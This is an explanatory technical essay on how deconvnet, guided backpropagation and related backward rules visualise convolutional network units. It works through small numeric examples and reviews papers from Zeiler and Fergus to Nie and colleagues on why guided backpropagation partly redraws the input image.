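*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* describes the procedure for a single unit:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record the switches at every max pooling layer.
2. Keep the response of the chosen unit and set all the other responses in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value at the position its switch recorded, with zeros elsewhere in the window.
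4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter: apply the layer's transposed convolution.

The program repeats steps 3 to 5 for each layer until it reaches the pixels, skipping step 3 where a layer has no pooling. It does not rectify the pixels, so the picture can have negative values. The signal starts at the unit's response, whereas a gradient starts at 1, but this difference only multiplies the whole picture by a positive number.

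The backward pass skips the network's contrast normalisation, which rescales each response according to the activity in other feature maps.

Zeiler and Fergus justify step 4 by noting that the forward ReLU makes every feature map non-negative, so a valid reconstruction of a feature map should be non-negative too. This makes sense if the backward signal is an estimate of the feature map. If it is a gradient, a negative value means that a stronger response at that position would make the chosen unit respond less. Rectifying the signal discards this information at every layer.

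Zeiler and Fergus say in a footnote that they also tried the mask from the forward pass, which is the gradient's rule, and that the pictures were "significantly less clear". They therefore chose the deconvnet's backward rule based on how the pictures looked. They report no test of which version describes the unit more accurately.

### The five-pixel example

The image (1, 2, 0, 1, 3) gave the first-layer responses (1, 1, −3), and the second-layer unit had the weights (2, −1, 1) and a response of 1. The gradient and the deconvnet start with the same signal and part ways at the ReLU:

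```
                               gradient              deconvnet
signal at the ReLU's output    2  -1   1             2  -1   1
signal at the ReLU's input     2  -1   0             2   0   1
signal at the pixels           2  -1  -2   1   0     2   0  -1   0  -1
```

In matrix notation, the gradient is C₁ᵀ D₁ c and the deconvnet's picture is C₁ᵀ [c]₊, where [c]₊ is c with its negative entries set to zero.

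The deconvnet has lost the influence of the second response, which was active and fed into the unit with a weight of −1. The second response comes from the second pixel minus the fourth, so brightening the fourth pixel from 1 to 1.1 lowers that response to 0.9 and raises the unit's response to 1.1. The gradient predicts this increase, but the deconvnet gives both pixels a value of 0.

The deconvnet also adds an influence that did not exist in this image. The third response was −3, so the forward ReLU blocked it and it contributed nothing. But its weight is positive, so the deconvnet lets the signal through. As a result, the third pixel goes from −2 to −1, and the fifth pixel gets −1 even though no small change to it affects the unit. The fifth pixel's −1 would be correct only if that pixel were below 0, where the third response becomes active.

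The deconvnet's picture here shows the pattern that the unit's positive weights favour, whichever of those weights were in use. Apart from its overall strength, the picture would be the same for any image that activates the unit, because nothing in the backward pass depends on the image. In a real network, only the max-pooling switches tie the picture to a particular photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the deconvnet does not always work well in networks without max pooling.

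### How the switches shape the picture

Two rows of six pixels show how much of a picture can come from the switches. Both rows go through the first filter, (1, 0, −1), and then max pooling with windows of two. The chosen unit weights the two pooled values by 2 and 1, and the signal starts at 1.

```
                           image A                  image B
pixels                     3   3   0   2   0   0    2   4   2   1   0   0
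first-layer responses      3   1   0   2            0   3   2   1
after pooling              3   2                    3   2
signal from the unit       2   1                    2   1
after unpooling            2   0   0   1            0   2   1   0
picture                    2   0  -2   1   0  -1    0   2   1  -2  -1   0
```

The unit receives 3 and 2 from both images, so its response is 8 in both cases. The two pictures still differ, because the two copies of the first-layer filter lie three pixels apart in A and one pixel apart in B. The unit's weights determine which copies appear and how strong they are, but the image determines their exact arrangement.

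The gradient has the same property, correctly, because the pixels that affect the unit are in different places. But the filter does not require that arrangement, and a viewer who saw only picture B might wrongly conclude that the unit detects two edges next to each other.

The stochastic pooling experiments show a similar effect. Zeiler and Fergus projected the third layer's feature maps for a photograph of a horse back to the pixels. With max pooling, the resulting picture contained many of the photograph's edges. When they drew the pooling positions from the distribution the network had computed, the picture kept its structure, with only small local deformations. Zeiler reports that almost all the structure disappeared when they kept the same filters but drew the positions uniformly at random, especially in the lower layers.

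Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge this dependence in the ImageNet paper. They write that because the switches are "peculiar to a given input image", the picture from one unit resembles a small piece of that image, with its structures weighted by how much they contribute to the response.

### What they found in layers 2 to 5

Zeiler and Fergus trained the network for 70 epochs, or passes over the data, which took 12 days on one graphics card. They ran ImageNet's validation photographs through the trained network and randomly selected feature maps from each of layers two to five. They took each map's nine strongest responses and displayed each one as a deconvnet picture beside the image patch it came from.

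| Layer | What the displayed feature maps respond to |
|---|---|
| 2 | Corners and other combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | Textures such as mesh patterns, and printed text |
| 4 | Parts specific to a class, such as dog faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

The nine pictures for one map usually look alike, and in the higher layers they match despite larger differences in position and pose. The patches beside them vary more because they include everything else in the receptive field. By the receptive field formula, a unit in the fifth layer of this network depends on a square 139 pixels wide, more than half the width of the photograph.

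One map in layer 5 shows why the deconvnet pictures are useful. Its nine image patches contain various foreground objects and seem to have little in common, but the deconvnet pictures leave out the objects and show the grass behind them.

The descriptions in the table are two people's impressions of a small sample. A layer-5 map in this network has 13×13 units, so 50,000 validation photographs produce about 8.5 million responses, and the display shows nine of them. It does not show what activates the map more weakly. Zeiler and Fergus name another limitation, that each picture covers a single unit and not the joint activity of a layer.

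Zeiler and Fergus also warn that the pictures are "not samples from the model". The 2010 model could generate images, and its makers drew random samples from it to see what it had learned. A classifier has no process for generating images. A deconvnet picture of a dog's face always comes from a particular photograph that already contained the face, so the network did not produce it by itself, and it is not a typical example of what the filter responds to.

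### Watching the features develop

Zeiler and Fergus also saved the network at eight points between the 1st and the 64th epoch. At each point they displayed the strongest response of selected feature maps across the training set. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50 epochs. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that a network has to train until it fully converges.

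Some of the pictures changed abruptly from one point in training to the next because a different photograph now gave the strongest response. A small change in the weights can reverse the order of two photographs with nearly equal responses, so an abrupt change in the picture need not mean an abrupt change in the filter. The slow development of the upper layers is a more reliable finding than any single jump, because it appeared across many maps.

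### Using the pictures to change the network

Zeiler and Fergus next looked for faults in AlexNet's design. Its first-layer filters had very fine and very coarse patterns, with few in between. The deconvnet pictures of the second layer showed aliasing, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4.

Aliasing happens when samples are too far apart to follow a fine pattern. If a filter responds to stripes that repeat every five pixels, its responses at a stride of 1 also repeat every five pixels. At a stride of 4, the filter lands slightly earlier in the pattern at each step, so its responses repeat only every twenty pixels. The second layer therefore receives a signal like the one broad stripes would produce. A stride of 2 is small enough to avoid aliasing with these stripes.

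They reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The new second-layer pictures had no visible aliasing, and fewer of the first-layer filters were "dead". The error on ImageNet's validation photographs also fell. The table gives the share of photographs for which the right class was missing from the network's first guess or from its first five:

| Network | First guess | First five guesses |
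|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as originally published | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, as retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| 7×7 filters, stride 2 | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| 11×11 filters, stride 4, more filters in layers 3 to 5 | 38.3% | 16.4% |
| 7×7 filters, stride 2, more filters in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The new design's top-five error was 1.7 percentage points lower than the published AlexNet's. Averaging the predictions of several networks of the new design reduced the error on the separate test set to 14.8%, compared with 16.4% for a group of five AlexNets.

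The pictures suggested a change that improved the network, which is a practical success. The improvement is weaker evidence that aliasing caused the extra errors, because the new network differed in other ways. It also had a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet's had been split between two graphics cards. The smaller stride in the first layer also gives each of that layer's maps 110×110 units instead of 55×55, so the network does more computation and keeps more of the image whether or not aliasing matters.

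The fourth row, from Zeiler's thesis, adds to this doubt. That network kept AlexNet's large filters and stride of 4 but had more filters in the later layers, and its error was as low as that of the redesigned network. Between the last two rows, which have equally many filters in those layers, the new first layer lowers the error by only 0.4 points with five guesses. The networks may have differed in other details of training, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Many changes to a network can lower its error, so a lower error alone does not confirm the diagnosis that led to the change.

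### Covering the displayed region

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether the deconvnet pictures correspond to what activates a feature map. They slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the total activity of the layer-5 map with the strongest response. If a deconvnet picture showed the part of the photograph that activated the map, covering that part should reduce the activity.

It did so in the three examples shown in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. In one, a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the deconvnet picture of the strongest map showed the dog's face, and the map's activity dropped when the square covered the face. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped too, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

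The other two photographs show that the map with the strongest response does not always determine the class. In the photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to some lettering, but covering the wheel affected the classification most. In a photograph with people and an Afghan hound, the strongest map responded to faces, while the class depended on the dog. A deconvnet picture of a strong response can therefore show correctly what the map responds to but explain the network's classification poorly.

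The test is evidence that the pictures show which part of the photograph a unit responds to. It uses no backward pass, so it does not depend on the deconvnet's assumptions. An independent check is useful because a layer-5 unit can draw on a large part of the photograph, and the pictures single out a much smaller region within it. But the evidence is thin, because Zeiler and Fergus show only three photographs and give no average over a larger set. They also measured the activity of the whole map, although the picture belongs to a single unit. They considered the result enough to validate their other pictures, including the grass map, which they did not test this way.

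The grey square cannot test the detail inside the region because it covers a dog's eyes, nose and fur all at once. A plain white disc over the Pomeranian's face would have passed the test as well as a finely drawn face, and so would a copy of that part of the photograph. Zeiler and Fergus take the pictures' emphasis on dogs' eyes and noses to mean that these parts are important for telling classes apart. They may be right, but eyes and noses also have some of the strongest edges in a photograph of a dog, and the switches carry the positions of strong edges into the picture.

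One way to separate these explanations is to project several units back from the same photograph. Detail that belongs to a filter should change from unit to unit, while detail that the switches carry over from the photograph may stay the same.

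## Guided backpropagation

Another approach removes the switches, so that a deconvnet picture depends only on the filters. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and two colleagues did this in *Striving for Simplicity* by using a network without max pooling. The deconvnet failed on the network's higher layers, so they used guided backpropagation instead.

### A network without max pooling

They had removed the pooling because they suspected that a classifier needs it only to shrink the feature maps, which lets later filters cover more of the image. A convolution with a stride of 2 shrinks the maps just as well. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. One of their small networks had an error of 9.74% with max pooling and 9.08% with strided convolutions instead. The convolutions' extra weights account for some of this gain, since the error was 9.31% when they added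 convolutions but kept the pooling.

They then trained a network with 12 convolutional layers on ImageNet. Its top prediction was wrong for 41.2% of the validation images, close to the original AlexNet's 40.7%, though it had less than a sixth as many weights. The last convolutional layer has one feature map for each of the 1,000 classes, and the average of each map is the score for its class.

### What the deconvnet shows without switches

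Without switches, each filter's deconvnet picture depends only on the network's weights. A first-layer filter's picture is an image of its own weights. The second layer of this network has 1×1 filters, so a second-layer filter's picture is a weighted sum of the first-layer filters it weights positively. A third-layer filter combines 3×3 neighbouring positions and covers 19×19 pixels.

Springenberg and colleagues show these pictures for the first three layers. Gabor filters, the striped edge detectors usually found in a network's first layer, appear here only in the third. In higher layers, the deconvnet pictures have no sharp, recognisable structure.

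Their explanation is that lower layers respond to fairly specific patterns, so a single picture can represent a filter. Higher layers respond to the same thing in many forms, so no single image activates such a unit most strongly. For example, the second-layer unit that responds to vertical edges of either kind has two positive weights, so the deconvnet adds its two opposite edge filters and gets a blank picture. The gradient avoids this because it uses only the filter that is active in the photograph.

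This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The deconvnet also passes signals through units that were inactive, which could spoil a picture even for a unit with only one preferred pattern.

### The three backward rules

Guided backpropagation applies the gradient's mask and the deconvnet's mask together. Write Xₙ for the values that enter a ReLU and R for the backward signal, whichever method produced it. The rules are then:

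gradient: Rₙ = Rₙ₊₁ where Xₙ > 0, and 0 elsewhere

deconvnet: Rₙ = Rₙ₊₁ where Rₙ₊₁ > 0, and 0 elsewhere

guided backpropagation: Rₙ = Rₙ₊₁ where Xₙ > 0 and Rₙ₊₁ > 0, and 0 elsewhere.

The three methods treat convolutions and max pooling alike. In the five-pixel example, where the first-layer responses were (1, 1, −3), they give:

| | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
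| Signal at the ReLU's output | 2, −1, 1 | 2, −1, 1 | 2, −1, 1 |
| Signal at the ReLU's input | 2, −1, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Signal at the pixels | 2, −1, −2, 1, 0 | 2, 0, −1, 0, −1 | 2, 0, −2, 0, 0 |

Only the first response was both active and positively weighted, so the guided picture is a single copy of the first filter, multiplied by 2. The fifth pixel correctly gets 0, unlike in the deconvnet's picture. The second and fourth pixels also get 0, although small changes to either would change the unit's response.

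The forward mask makes the visualisation depend on the input image even in a network without pooling. Springenberg and colleagues suggest that the pattern of active ReLUs takes the place of the pooling switches.

### What happens when negative signals are dropped

Springenberg and his co-authors drop negative signals, which mark responses that weaken the chosen unit, to show what excites it. This probably also makes the picture less grainy. Guerzhoy suggested that the grain in a gradient comes from positive and negative effects that nearly cancel at each pixel. If so, dropping the negative signals leaves less to cancel.

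The picture then leaves out inhibition. If one unit responds to dog faces anywhere and another responds to them only when no cat is present, their pictures of the same dog may look identical. The rule can also remove influences that raise the response. Suppose channel A weakens channel B, and channel B weakens the chosen unit. Increasing A therefore strengthens the response, and the gradient is correctly positive along this route because it multiplies two negative weights. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal at B, so no signal reaches A by this route.

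Guided backpropagation can draw a pattern that has no effect on the unit being visualised. For example, if a second-layer unit subtracts the response of one first-layer filter from that of an identical filter, its response and gradient are 0 for every image. But wherever the two filters are active, guided backpropagation keeps the signal with weight 1, drops the one with weight −1 and draws the filter.

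In the five-pixel example, the guided picture is still the exact gradient of a unit, one with the weights (2, 0, 1) in place of (2, −1, 1). In a deeper network, generally no fixed change of weights gives a unit whose gradient is the guided picture. The sign of a signal in a lower layer depends on which ReLUs above it were active, so the connections to delete differ from one photograph to the next. The picture is therefore not the gradient of any quantity that the method defines, and *Striving for Simplicity* calls it an "imputed" version of the gradient. One can check a gradient by brightening a pixel slightly and measuring the response, but this check does not apply to a guided picture.

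### Comparing the pictures by eye

To test the deconvnet fairly, Springenberg and his co-authors created switches for it by replacing the trained network's strides with 2×2 max pooling. They then used all three methods to produce pictures of the strongest response in the last convolutional layer and in the layer of class scores, using four photographs for each layer.

Guided backpropagation gave the clearest pictures and worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. The added pooling may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, because a stride of 2 keeps the response at one fixed position in every four, while max pooling keeps the largest of the four. The later layers therefore received higher values than in training.

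As a control, they repeated the comparison on the last layer of CaffeNet, a network trained with max pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet for the four photographs they show, so the late change to the network is unlikely to have caused the whole difference.

They judged all of these pictures by eye and reported no measure of sharpness. They also described the new reconstructions as "significantly more accurate" but did not test accuracy, for example by covering parts of the photograph as Zeiler and Fergus had done. A backward pass that copied edges from the photograph would also produce sharp pictures, and later proofs show that guided backpropagation partly redraws its input.

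The advantage over the plain gradient can also be small. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) compared the two methods on photographs of buildings, using the 34-layer ResNet. The guided maps had fewer pixels with high values and looked only slightly sharper.

### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation from a class score produces a detailed picture but does not separate the classes well. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, the picture for "cat" may show both animals. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju and colleagues combined guided backpropagation with a coarse map that shows where the evidence for one class lies.

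The coarse map uses the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of the last convolutional layer. For each map, the program computes the gradient of the class score S at every unit and takes the average:

αₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all positions.

A large αₖ means that activity in channel k raises the score. The program then adds up the feature maps with these weights and removes the negative values:

map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …).

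If the last layer has 13×13 units and the photograph is 224 pixels wide, each value in the Grad-CAM map covers a square of about 17×17 pixels. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation picture. The product keeps the fine detail in the regions that favour the class and darkens the rest.

Selvaraju and his co-authors tested whether people could recognise the class from the pictures. OpenTrain's *Grad-CAM*, an online summary of the results, gives an accuracy of 61.23% for Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% for guided backpropagation alone. The improvement comes from the coarse map, which shows where to look. Multiplying by this smooth map can brighten or darken the lines of the guided picture but cannot correct them, so the improvement does not show that the lines are accurate.

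### Guided backpropagation in current software

Libraries with automatic differentiation need only a few extra lines for guided backpropagation. PyTorch's ordinary backward pass already applies the gradient's mask at each ReLU, so the program only has to remove the negative values that remain:

```
def keep_positive(module, grad_in, grad_out):
    return (grad_in[0].clamp(min=0),)

for m in model.modules():
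    if isinstance(m, torch.nn.ReLU):
        m.inplace = False
        m.register_full_backward_hook(keep_positive)
```

This code finds only ReLUs that are separate modules. If a network calls ReLU as a function, that ReLU uses the ordinary gradient without warning, and the resulting image mixes guided and ordinary backpropagation.

Researchers still use the method, including on data other than photographs. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity to measure how relevant each part of a recording is to the network's output. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes its pictures as sharper than those from the gradient or the deconvnet. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is more critical, mainly because the method's pictures change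 little when random weights replace the trained ones.

### Newer backward rules

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, discuss RectGrad, a stricter variant of guided backpropagation. It keeps a backpropagated signal only where the product of the signal and the response exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0, RectGrad is the same as guided backpropagation, because responses after a ReLU are never negative. A higher threshold keeps only the strongest contributions.

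Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, keep the forward pass the same but change the backward pass. At inactive ReLUs, where the gradient would set the signal to zero, they multiply it by a small number instead. With a factor of 0.1, the signal in the five-pixel example becomes (2, −1, 0.1), and the picture becomes (2, −1, −1.9, 1, −0.1). The fifth pixel has a small value again, although a small change to it has no effect.

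They use this rule to optimise images for a high class score. For an 18-layer ResNet, the new rule gave an average score of about 50 after 10 steps and about 330 after 500, compared with about 40 and 300 for the true gradient. These scores come from the unmodified network, so they don't depend on how the images look. An inexact gradient can therefore guide a search better than the true one, because it can reach patterns whose ReLUs are still inactive. However, the factor must stay small. At 0.3, images optimised for the class "poncho" showed animal faces.

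Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replace the mask with a gradual transition:

Rₙ = Φ(Xₙ/τ) × Rₙ₊₁.

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and τ sets how gradual the transition is. With their usual τ of 0.6, a response of 0 lets half of the signal through, −0.3 lets 31% through and 0.3 lets 69% through. For responses far from zero, the rule is almost the same as the gradient's. The responses in the five-pixel example were 1, 1 and −3, so the picture is about (1.9, −0.95, −1.9, 0.95, 0). Unlike guided backpropagation, this rule keeps negative signals.

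They soften max pooling in a similar way. Each value z in a window gets a share of the backward signal proportional to exp(z/τ), with τ = 0.3. If a window contains 1, 4 and 3.9 and the signal is 5, the gradient gives all of it to the 4. The softened rule gives about 2.9 to the 4 and 2.1 to the 3.9.

The justification is that a photograph could easily have been slightly different. If each response followed a bell curve centred on its actual value, Φ(Xₙ/τ) would be the fraction of cases in which the ReLU was active. The softened picture would then approximate the average gradient over similar images, as SmoothGrad does, but in a single backward pass. This also assumes that the responses vary independently, but neighbouring units in a convolutional layer share most of their pixels, so the approximation may be rough.

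Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two convolutional networks and a transformer, a type of network that uses attention layers. For a single backward pass through the convolutional networks, four of their five main measures were:

| Measure | ResNet-50, gradient | ResNet-50, softened | VGG11, gradient | VGG11, softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting how the score changes when random patches replace parts of the photograph (lower is better) | 83.3 | 6.0 | 100.1 | 16.3 |
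| Correlation between a region's value in the map and the drop in score when grey covers it | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Share of the map on the right class, in mosaics of photographs | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Largest relative change in the map after faint changes to the photograph (lower is better) | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

They also used the rule inside SmoothGrad and two other procedures. Of all 60 comparisons with the gradient, 46 showed an improvement, seven showed a decline and seven were inconclusive.

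This is much stronger evidence than a judgement by eye. Some of the gain follows from the design, since a gradual transition cannot abruptly switch a signal on or off when the photograph changes slightly. The patch tests also involve large changes, whereas a gradient describes only very small ones, so the softened map may be better at predicting the effect of replacing a patch but less accurate for a single pixel.

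In a less favourable result, they followed the softened signal for five steps on ResNet-50 and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the maps for the correct class and a random other class, compared with almost zero for ordinary gradient steps. They suggest that the classes may share visual features, but part of each map may also depend little on the chosen class.

The comparison did not include guided backpropagation, so it does not show which of the two rules is better. It also covered only class scores, and units inside the network were left to future work.

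## Why guided backpropagation redraws the input image

Guided backpropagation can produce a recognisable image of a cat even from an untrained network with random weights. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, attribute this to image recovery, meaning that the method partly copies the input image whichever output one chooses. They prove this for a small random network and extend it to deeper and trained networks with experiments and less rigorous arguments.

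### The network in the proof

The network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of linear outputs. The convolutional layer has N filters with p weights each, and it applies them at J positions in the image x. Write wᵢ for the weights of filter i and yⱼ for the patch of p pixel values at position j. The response wᵢ·yⱼ is the usual sum of weight times pixel, and output k is

fₖ(x) = Σ Vᵢⱼₖ ReLU(wᵢ·yⱼ), summed over all filters i and positions j.

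Every filter weight and every output weight V is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c, so the outputs do not represent any class.

At each position, the backward pass draws a weighted sum of the filters. The backward rules decide which filters enter the sum:

gradient: the sum of V × w over the active filters

deconvnet: the sum of V × w over the filters with positive V

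guided backpropagation: the sum of V × w over the filters that are active and have positive V.

The program then puts these sums back at their positions in the image and adds them where they overlap. The first theorem is that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately x for every output k, apart from its overall strength. The second is that the gradient and the deconvnet return approximately random noise.

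### Why the active filters add up to the patch

A patch of p pixels and a filter of p weights can both be treated as arrows in a space of p dimensions. The filter is active when its arrow lies less than 90° from the patch's arrow, so every active filter points at least slightly towards the patch. The filter's sideways part is equally likely to point in any sideways direction. These sideways parts average out over many active filters, leaving an arrow in the direction of the patch.

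The backward weights decide whether this arrow survives. Because V and w are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

| | Average backward weight | Average filter | Average of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | c/√(2π), towards the patch | 0 |
| Deconvnet | c/√(2π) | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | c/√(2π) | c/√(2π), towards the patch | c²/(2π), towards the patch |

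Filters and weights that a rule removes count as zero in these averages. With the gradient, the active filters point towards the patch, but about half of them have negative weights, so the two halves cancel. The deconvnet has only positive weights, but it includes the inactive filters, which point away from the patch and cancel the active ones. In both methods, only random deviations from the average are left, and these look like noise. Guided backpropagation avoids both cancellations because it keeps only active filters with positive weights.

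The final step of the proof adds up the overlapping patches. Each recovered patch has the same strength, because the average filter depends on the patch's direction but not its length. Nie and colleagues also assume that all the patches in the original image have equal length, which makes the sum proportional to the image except near the border. Real photographs do not satisfy this assumption, since a dark patch is a shorter vector than a bright one. The recovered image should therefore have the structure of the original but not its contrast, with faint patches drawn too strongly.

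### A two-dimensional example

Take a patch of only two pixels with the values (1, 0), and three filters of length 1 at angles of −45°, 0° and 45° to it. All three are active. Let the chosen output weight them by −1, 1 and 1:

| Filter | Weights | Response | Backward weight | Part of the gradient | Part of the guided picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71 | −1 | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) |
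| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Sum | | | | (1, 1.41) | (1.71, 0.71) |

The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The cosine with the patch is 0.58 for the gradient and 0.92 for the guided picture.

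A second output with the weights 1, 1 and −1 has the gradient (1, −1.41) and the guided picture (1.71, −0.71). The two outputs' gradients point in quite different directions, with a cosine of −0.33. They should differ, because brightening the second pixel raises the first output and lowers the second. The guided pictures are more alike, with a cosine of 0.71, because both mainly show the patch.

The deconvnet would give the same result as guided backpropagation here, because every filter is active. Suppose the network also has filters at 135° and 180°, each with a backward weight of 1. Neither responds to the patch, so the guided picture stays the same. The deconvnet adds them anyway and gets (0, 1.41), which is at right angles to the patch.

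### Why small filters matter

Three filters are too few for the sideways parts to cancel fully. The number needed depends on the size of the filter, because a larger filter has more sideways directions in which a random error can remain. For one patch, the squared length of the recovered arrow is N²c⁴/(4π²), while the squared length of the random error is about Npc⁴/4. The guided sum therefore has a cosine of about

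1/√(1 + π²p/N)

with the patch. Filters of size 3×3×3 have 27 weights, and 1,000 of them would give a cosine of 0.89. Overlap improves on this, because a pixel belongs to several patches whose errors partly cancel.

Nie and colleagues derive a similar bound, in which the number of filters needed grows in proportion to p/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the average filter. For 3×3×3 filters and an error below 0.1, they estimate that at most on the order of a thousand filters are needed.

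A fully connected unit takes in the whole image, so for a 224×224 colour image p is 150,528. With 4,096 such units, the formula gives a cosine of only 0.05. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a random network with 4,096 fully connected hidden units did produce noise, while one with 256 convolutional filters of size 7×7×3 and a stride of 2 redrew a photograph of a tabby cat. Adding filters or hidden units made the guided picture clearer, but even 70,000 fully connected units, with the photograph reduced to 64×64 pixels, gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

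A network with random weights can also produce the sharp pictures that made guided backpropagation attractive, so a sharp picture is not evidence that the network has learned to detect what the picture shows.

### How max pooling changes the deconvnet

The second theorem, which seems to show that the deconvnet does not recover the image, applies only without max pooling. With pooling, the deconvnet sends each signal to the recorded position of the maximum, called the switch. A filter rarely has the maximum at a position where it was inactive, because its value there after the ReLU is 0. The switches therefore keep most signals away from inactive filters, much as the forward mask does in guided backpropagation, so the deconvnet also starts to redraw the image.

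This agrees with *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), which predicts that a deconvnet without pooling will show average features rather than an explanation of a single photograph.

The switches are an imperfect substitute for the mask. If every filter response in a window is negative, the ReLU sets them all to 0, but the program still records one of them as the maximum. An active response also gets no signal if another response in its window is larger. Adding more filters does not remove these errors, so the deconvnet cannot recover the image exactly. Nie and colleagues suggest that this may explain the texture-like patterns in its pictures.

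Their experiments with the tabby photograph follow the predictions:

| Network | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, random weights | Noise | Noise | Recognisable cat |
| The same with max pooling | Noise | Recognisable cat | Recognisable cat |
| One fully connected hidden layer, random weights | Noise | Noise | Noise |
| VGG-16, random weights | Noise | Cat with all fine details | Cat with all fine details |
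| VGG-16, trained | Noisy | Cat with texture-like patterns | Clean cat, some background missing |

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, so the fourth row also tests the effect of depth. For deep random networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signal arriving at the first layer's feature maps is again approximately independent draws from a bell curve centred on 0. The layers above then make no difference, and the proof for one layer applies.

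That argument treats a single weight and whether a unit is active as independent, because the weight hardly affects the unit's activity. But the first theorem depends on this small effect, added up over many filters. The effect makes the signal at each layer resemble that layer's own responses, which should help guided backpropagation redraw the image, so including it would not weaken the criticism of the method.

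### What training changes

The filters in a trained network no longer point in all directions. First-layer filters mostly detect edges and colour contrasts, so a flat patch of sky may activate none of them. Nie and colleagues call the directions that activate no filter a "dead zone". In the two-dimensional example, the three filters leave a dead zone between 135° and 225°, so a patch at 180° produces a blank picture. A patch at 120° activates only the 45° filter, so guided backpropagation draws the 45° pattern instead of the patch.

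Each later layer blocks more of the image in this way. Guided backpropagation redraws what is left, which is why Nie and colleagues describe the result as partial recovery. Its pictures from the trained VGG-16 look much like the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel the value of the pixel to its left, but guided backpropagation also removes some of the background.

They located this filtering by combining trained and random layers in VGG-16. They used trained weights up to a certain convolutional layer and random weights above it. More of the background disappeared as the number of trained convolutional layers increased. Once the trained layers reached the first convolution of the fifth block, training the rest made almost no difference to the picture, even though the rest include the fully connected layers that produce the class scores.

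A second series of experiments used a fully trained network and randomised one layer at a time. Randomising the first layer made the picture blurry. Randomising a layer in the third block left the picture clean but with much of the background, while randomising one in the fifth block left it clean without the background. The early filters therefore have the largest effect on what a viewer sees. Separate tests examine how randomised weights affect several methods.

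Nie and colleagues explain why the choice of class matters so little by comparing the weights of two randomly selected units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. Because the histograms of these weights are almost the same, they conclude that guided backpropagation produces almost the same picture for both units and, by extension, for all the others in the layer. The picture for a class score is a sum of these pictures with positive weights, so it also looks the same for every class.

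The histograms alone do not support this conclusion. Two units can have the same collection of weights attached to different channels, as in the two-dimensional example, where both outputs have the weights −1, 1 and 1 but in a different order. The averaging from the proof is the better explanation. A fully connected unit in VGG-16 combines 25,088 values, so many different patterns of positive weights can give nearly the same sum.

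### Pictures for different outputs

Nie and colleagues used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet's test set to measure how much the picture depends on the choice of output. For each photograph, they chose two classes at random, made a picture for each class and calculated the distance between the two pictures (the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels). The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, in both the random and the trained VGG-16. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation.

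This is strong evidence that the guided picture hardly depends on the class, but weaker evidence for the other conclusion, that the gradient highlights the pixels that matter for a class. Two unrelated noise pictures are also far apart, and the gradient pictures for different outputs were far apart even in the random network, where the outputs have no meaning. A large distance shows that the gradient changes with the output, but not whether the change is informative.

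The same caution applies to a test with an adversarial image, a photograph with a tiny change designed to make the network misclassify it. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient picture changed considerably, while the guided and deconvnet pictures stayed almost the same. The guided picture therefore showed a panda in both cases, with no sign of the error. But Smilkov and colleagues had found that faint noise changes the gradient sharply even when the class stays the same, so the new label may not have caused the change in the gradient picture.

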